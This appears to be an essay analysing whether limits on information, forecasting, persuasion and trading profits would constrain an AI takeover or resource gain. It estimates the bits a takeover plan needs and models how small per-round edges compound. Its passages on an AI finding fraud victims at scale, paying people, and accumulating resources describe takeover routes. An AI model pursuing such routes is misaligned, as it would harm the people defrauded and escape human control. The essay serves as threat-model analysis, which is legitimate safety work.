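Forecasters can test the first prediction by answering the same questions as AI systems. *AI is not normal technology* cites results from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models have overtaken the typical member of the public and are about 20% behind superforecasters. In October 2025 the institute projected that the models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, but the essay cites a more recent projection of mid-2027. The title of the writer Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is more optimistic. His piece compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the website Metaculus.

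Even if AI models match the superforecasters' score, that will not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do much better than trained people. If many different systems then level off at about that score instead of continuing to improve, that would support the idea of a limit, at least for the information available to those systems.

Alexander, in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, argues that AI might improve on prediction markets by perhaps four to twelve percentage points, and that even this could be extremely valuable. Kelly's betting formula shows how a small gain in accuracy can produce a large gain in wealth. Suppose a forecaster finds events that the market gives a 50% chance but that really have a 54% chance. If they bet the best fraction of their money each time, they would typically multiply it by about 25 over 1,000 bets. With a 12-point advantage,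 they would typically multiply it by about 18 over 100 bets. These figures assume, among other things, that enough people will take the other side.

*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander relies too much on recent progress continuing, and that he concedes too much to Narayanan and Kapoor in the case where they are right about irreducible error. A low ceiling on forecasting elections would tell us little about the ceiling on writing software or designing machines, where an agent can test its work and try again.

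### Persuasion and self-interest

The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, including one in which an AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. The LessWrong essay also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases involve serious harm, but without a comparison to trained human persuaders, they cannot show that an AI is more persuasive.

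Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, an AI could still have far more influence than any person. Suppose an AI and a skilled fraudster each succeed once in 1,000 attempts. A fraudster who makes ten attempts a day finds a victim about every 100 days, while an AI that holds a million conversations a day finds about 1,000 victims daily. An AI with money would also have less need to persuade people to act against their own interests, because it could pay them for work they were glad to do.

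## Counting the bits that a takeover or a resource gain would need

Anyone who argues that limited information rules out a takeover has to estimate how many bits a takeover would require. Nobody can calculate that number for the real world, but an invented example gives a sense of scale and suggests that the total amount of information is very unlikely to be what stops an AI. But an agent with plenty of information can still lack the few bits it needs, and in some cases no amount of intelligence would supply them.

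### A plan of a thousand steps

Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps, with 100 options at each, and exactly one sequence of choices works. Picking one option out of 100 takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the whole plan takes about 6,644 bits, or 830 bytes, roughly the length of a short email.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model the size of Talkie could memorise seven million such plans. A gigabit-per-second network link could deliver 150,000 plans a second. Even a plan with a million steps and a million options at each step would take 2.5 megabytes, about the size of a photograph.

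The example probably overstates what an agent needs, because more than one plan usually works. If any of ten options would work at each step, the plan takes half as many bits. The agent also doesn't have to observe every bit of its plan. It can deduce some steps from rules it already knows, and choose later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones.

### Why the right bits may be hard to get

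An agent that knows 990 of the 1,000 steps has 99% of the information. If it has to guess the other ten, its chance of success is one in 10²⁰. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves that if all targets are equally likely and picking one out takes K bits, a searcher with I bits of information about the target has at most an (I + 1)/K chance of success. For this agent the limit is 99%, so like the cap from Fano's inequality, it can be far above the actual chance of success.

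The same 6,644-bit plan can be easy or impossible to find, depending on the feedback the agent gets. If the agent learns after each try whether that step was right, it needs about 50 tries per step, or 50,000 in all. If it learns only at the end whether the whole plan worked, it faces 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible plans, and no computer could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

An agent needs less than a minute to make 50,000 tries at a thousand a second, but 137 years at one a day. Trial and error is useless if the first wrong choice ends the whole attempt and the agent can't start again. An agent that has the full plan still needs the money, machines or helpers to carry it out.

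A large flow of data can still lack the information an agent needs. Majumdar and colleagues mention the debate over whether a self-driving car with only cameras can be as safe as one with more kinds of sensor. Cameras supply millions of bits a second, but if they miss an obstacle in fog, better software can't detect it from their images.

### Keys, forecasts and slow experiments

A random key that has not leaked is the clearest case of a limit that applies to agents of any intelligence. An agent with one try at a 256-bit key has one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of guessing it, and as with perfect secrecy, no amount of thinking improves those odds. The limit no longer holds if the key leaks or the device that generated it was not truly random.

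Events beyond the prediction horizon are similar, but some events that look unpredictable lie within it. AI Impacts notes that turbulence in the Sun's atmosphere causes solar storms, which makes them hard to predict for the same reason as the weather. The slow movement of rock deep in the Earth may also be chaotic, but errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much, so that chaos is not why earthquakes are hard to forecast. They are hard to forecast partly because what happens inside a fault is hard to measure, which better instruments might make easier.

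Other facts emerge only from slow experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 additives keeps a battery from wearing out, and each test takes a year. Testing them one at a time could take 999 years. A better researcher numbers the additives in binary, which takes ten digits, and runs ten tests at once. The first battery contains every additive whose first digit is 1, the second every additive whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the additives don't interfere with each other, each result gives one digit of the working additive's number, so the researcher can identify it after one year.

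Good design has cut the time needed from 999 years to one, but it can't shorten the year a battery takes to age. To go faster, the researcher would have to find an early sign of wear or predict the result from known chemistry. Some experiments also need many subjects. A drug trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000.

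### Matching pennies

Some opponents can make themselves impossible to outguess. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each secretly choose heads or tails. Alice wins a penny if the choices match, and Bob wins one if they differ. If Alice chooses heads with probability a and Bob with probability b, she wins with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

When b is one half, Alice's chance of winning is one half whatever she does. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing at random with set probabilities, and Bob's is unexploitable here because no opponent can do better than break even against it. If Bob instead chooses heads 60% of the time, Alice can win 60% of rounds by always choosing heads.

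Bob's choices must also be independent of each other. If he alternates between heads and tails, he chooses each half the time, but Alice will soon win every round. If he instead tosses a fair coin that she can't see, her observations carry no information about his next choice, and even the most intelligent possible opponent will win only half the rounds on average.

People who rely on their own sense of randomness do worse. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine, built by D. W. Hagelbarger in the 1950s, that looked for patterns in people's choices. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, which is only 53.3%, but luck alone would produce such a lead about once in 20 billion attempts. The paper's own program estimates how many steps ahead a person is reasoning, such as "she will repeat her last choice" or "she expects me to think that". It updates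 the estimate after every round and beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

Language models are also easy to predict in this game. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two options with equal probability and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of the six chose each option about half the time but switched in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who always bet on a switch would have won that often.

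Foster also used a version of the game in which one player gets a larger prize for matching on one of the options. To be unexploitable, that player must still choose each option half the time, so that the opponent has no reason to prefer either one. But when the larger prize was eight times the base amount, the models chose the option that offered it at least 95% of the time after reasoning, and 96% of people in an earlier experiment chose it too. An opponent can earn a third more against a player who always chooses that option than against one who chooses evenly.

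With a random-number tool, all six models could follow set probabilities closely. In the game, some models often did not use the tool, and an opponent could still gain 4% to 14% against four of the six. Randomising takes little effort and can defend against a much more intelligent opponent, but a player has to know the right probabilities and stick to them.

An unexploitable strategy guarantees a draw only in an even game. Suppose one player hides a coin in one of ten boxes and the other may open one box. If both play perfectly, the seeker finds the coin 10% of the time. If the seeker may open five boxes, that rises to 50%, without the seeker being any cleverer. In many real contests, nobody knows the unexploitable strategy.

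### How a trader's own orders limit profits

In trading, as Kelly's result shows, information limits how fast wealth can grow. How much a trader can make in total also depends on other people's money and on how far the trader's own orders move the price. Researchers have measured this second effect in detail. For an order of size Q in a share with a daily trading volume of V, the price moves on average by

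c × (daily volatility) × √(Q/V)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and c is a number close to one. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this formula on eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Across 2,299 datasets on individual shares, the average exponent was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and correcting for a small bias in the method brought it to 0.500. The average c was 0.84. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same exponent for Apple shares, with a c of about 0.7, or 0.34 after a correction.

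Suppose a share trades $100 million a day with a daily volatility of 2%, and only one trader knows that it is underpriced by 1%. With the Tokyo average for c, buying $35 million of it raises the price by 1%, which leaves no reason to buy more. If the price rises along the square-root curve during the purchase, the trader pays on average two-thirds of that 1% and keeps the remaining third as profit, about $118,000. A trader with $10 billion could make no more from the same fact. With the lowest estimate of c, the maximum profit would be about six times larger.

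Better information can still raise a trader's profit substantially. In this model the maximum profit grows with the cube of the mispricing, so a trader who spots a 1% error can earn eight times as much as one who spots a 0.5% error. But the profit from each error is limited, and the trader has to keep finding new ones.

### How returns fall as funds grow

Studies of investment funds show the same effect on a larger scale. They use a model in which a fund of size w earns a yearly return of

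a − bw

above what investors could get from standard strategies. Here a is the extra return on the first dollar, and b measures how quickly that return falls as the fund grows. The fund's yearly gain in dollars is aw − bw², which is greatest at a size of a/2b, where it equals a²/4b.

*Value Creation in the Hedge Fund Industry* (Ardia and Barras, 2024) estimated these numbers for 2,517 hedge funds. On average, the first dollar earned an extra 12.5% a year, and every additional $10 million reduced the return by 1.5 percentage points. A fund with exactly these averages would gain the most, $2.6 million a year, at a size of about $42 million. Real funds vary widely. Their best sizes averaged $164 million, but their actual sizes averaged $316 million, so many had grown too large for their strategies.

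Barras, Gagliardini and Scaillet estimate in *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry* that the extra return on the first dollar is 3.0% a year for American mutual funds. If b stayed the same, a fund ten times as skilled as the average hedge fund would gain 100 times as much, or $260 million a year. But b would probably rise too, because both studies found that the best ideas tend to be the hardest to scale up.

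Splitting the money among many funds may not help. Forsberg, Gallagher and Warren (2022), in *Capacity Constraints in Hedge Funds*, found that a hedge fund's performance falls as the total money following similar strategies grows. Performance was less consistently related to the fund's own size. A thousand copies of one AI trader would compete for the same opportunities.

Even the most successful funds face this limit. Bloomberg reported that Medallion, a fast-trading fund run by Renaissance Technologies, returned 38.5% a year after fees from the end of 1989 to 2006. A larger Renaissance fund, which holds shares for months or longer, returned 12.8% a year in its early years. At Medallion's rate, $10 billion would grow to $6.7 trillion in 20 years. But Financial Advisor's *Renaissance Technologies to Shut Small Hedge Fund* describes Medallion as a $10 billion fund open only to the firm's insiders.

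Citadel manages about $78 billion and, according to *Citadel Plans to Return About $3.5 Billion in 2026 Profits to Investors* (2026), returned about $33 billion between 2017 and 2025. Returning money keeps a firm's capital in line with the opportunities it can find.

The opportunities may also be shrinking. Yang, Havranek and colleagues (2024) collected 1,019 estimates of hedge fund performance from 74 studies and found a strong downward trend. They estimate that current returns beyond the reward for known risks are close to zero.

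These figures come from funds run by people, and an AI might find opportunities that people have missed. They also apply only to trading. A company that invents a cheaper battery creates something new to sell, so its income doesn't depend on investors' mistakes. Evidence that trading profits are limited is therefore weak evidence that an AI's total resources are limited.

### A small edge over many rounds

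A takeover depends on how an AI compares with its opponents, not on whether it reaches some absolute level of ability. A limit that applies equally to everyone doesn't protect the weaker side. If nobody can forecast the weather more than 14 days ahead, a forecaster who can forecast 12 days ahead still has an advantage over one who can forecast only 8.

Even a small difference can decide a long contest. Suppose the stronger side wins each round with probability 51%, and the rounds are independent. Over 10,000 rounds it wins 5,100 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. It would finish behind only if it fell more than 100 wins, or two standard deviations, below that average, so it has about a 98% chance of winning more rounds than its opponent. Over 1,001 rounds the chance is 74%, and over 101 rounds it is 58%.

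In some contests, each round also transfers resources. Suppose the two sides have 200 units between them, the loser of each round gives one unit to the winner, and they continue until one side has everything. The stronger side's chance of taking everything depends on its edge in each round and on how many units it starts with.

| Stronger side's starting units | Chance with no edge | Chance at 51% per round | Chance at 55% per round |
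|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 5% | 33% | 87% |
| 50 of 200 | 25% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 of 200 | 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A newcomer with a 51% chance of winning each round and a twentieth of the resources usually loses everything early on, though much less often than a newcomer with no edge. At 55%, it usually wins. In the model, the edge never changes, and neither side can stop playing, get help or learn from its losses. Real opponents can do all three, and in a game like matching pennies they can remove the edge by choosing each move with a coin toss.

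### Too few rounds, or rounds that share their luck

The weaker side benefits from a short contest. Suppose both sides start with 100 units and the stronger side has a 51% chance of winning each round. If they play for one unit at a time until one side has nothing left, the weaker side wins about 2% of the time. If they stake everything on a single round, it wins 49% of the time. A small edge therefore helps little when a few large events, such as one election or one court case, decide the contest.

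A small edge also helps less when the same luck affects many rounds. If the results of any two rounds have a correlation of 0.01, then 10,000 rounds are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and the stronger side's chance of winning most of the 10,000 falls from 98% to about 58%.

Investors face this problem when many funds make similar bets. *Walleye Capital Plans to Return About $2 Billion to Clients* (2026) reports that crowded bets on technology shares hurt several large hedge funds in October 2026. Walleye lost 5.9% that month, its worst result since March 2020.

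An AI that runs as many copies has a similar weakness. Foster points out that what an opponent learns by playing against one copy of a model could help it beat other copies used in similar ways. A million contests fought by identical copies may therefore amount to far fewer independent rounds, and a flaw that makes one copy lose could make the others lose too.
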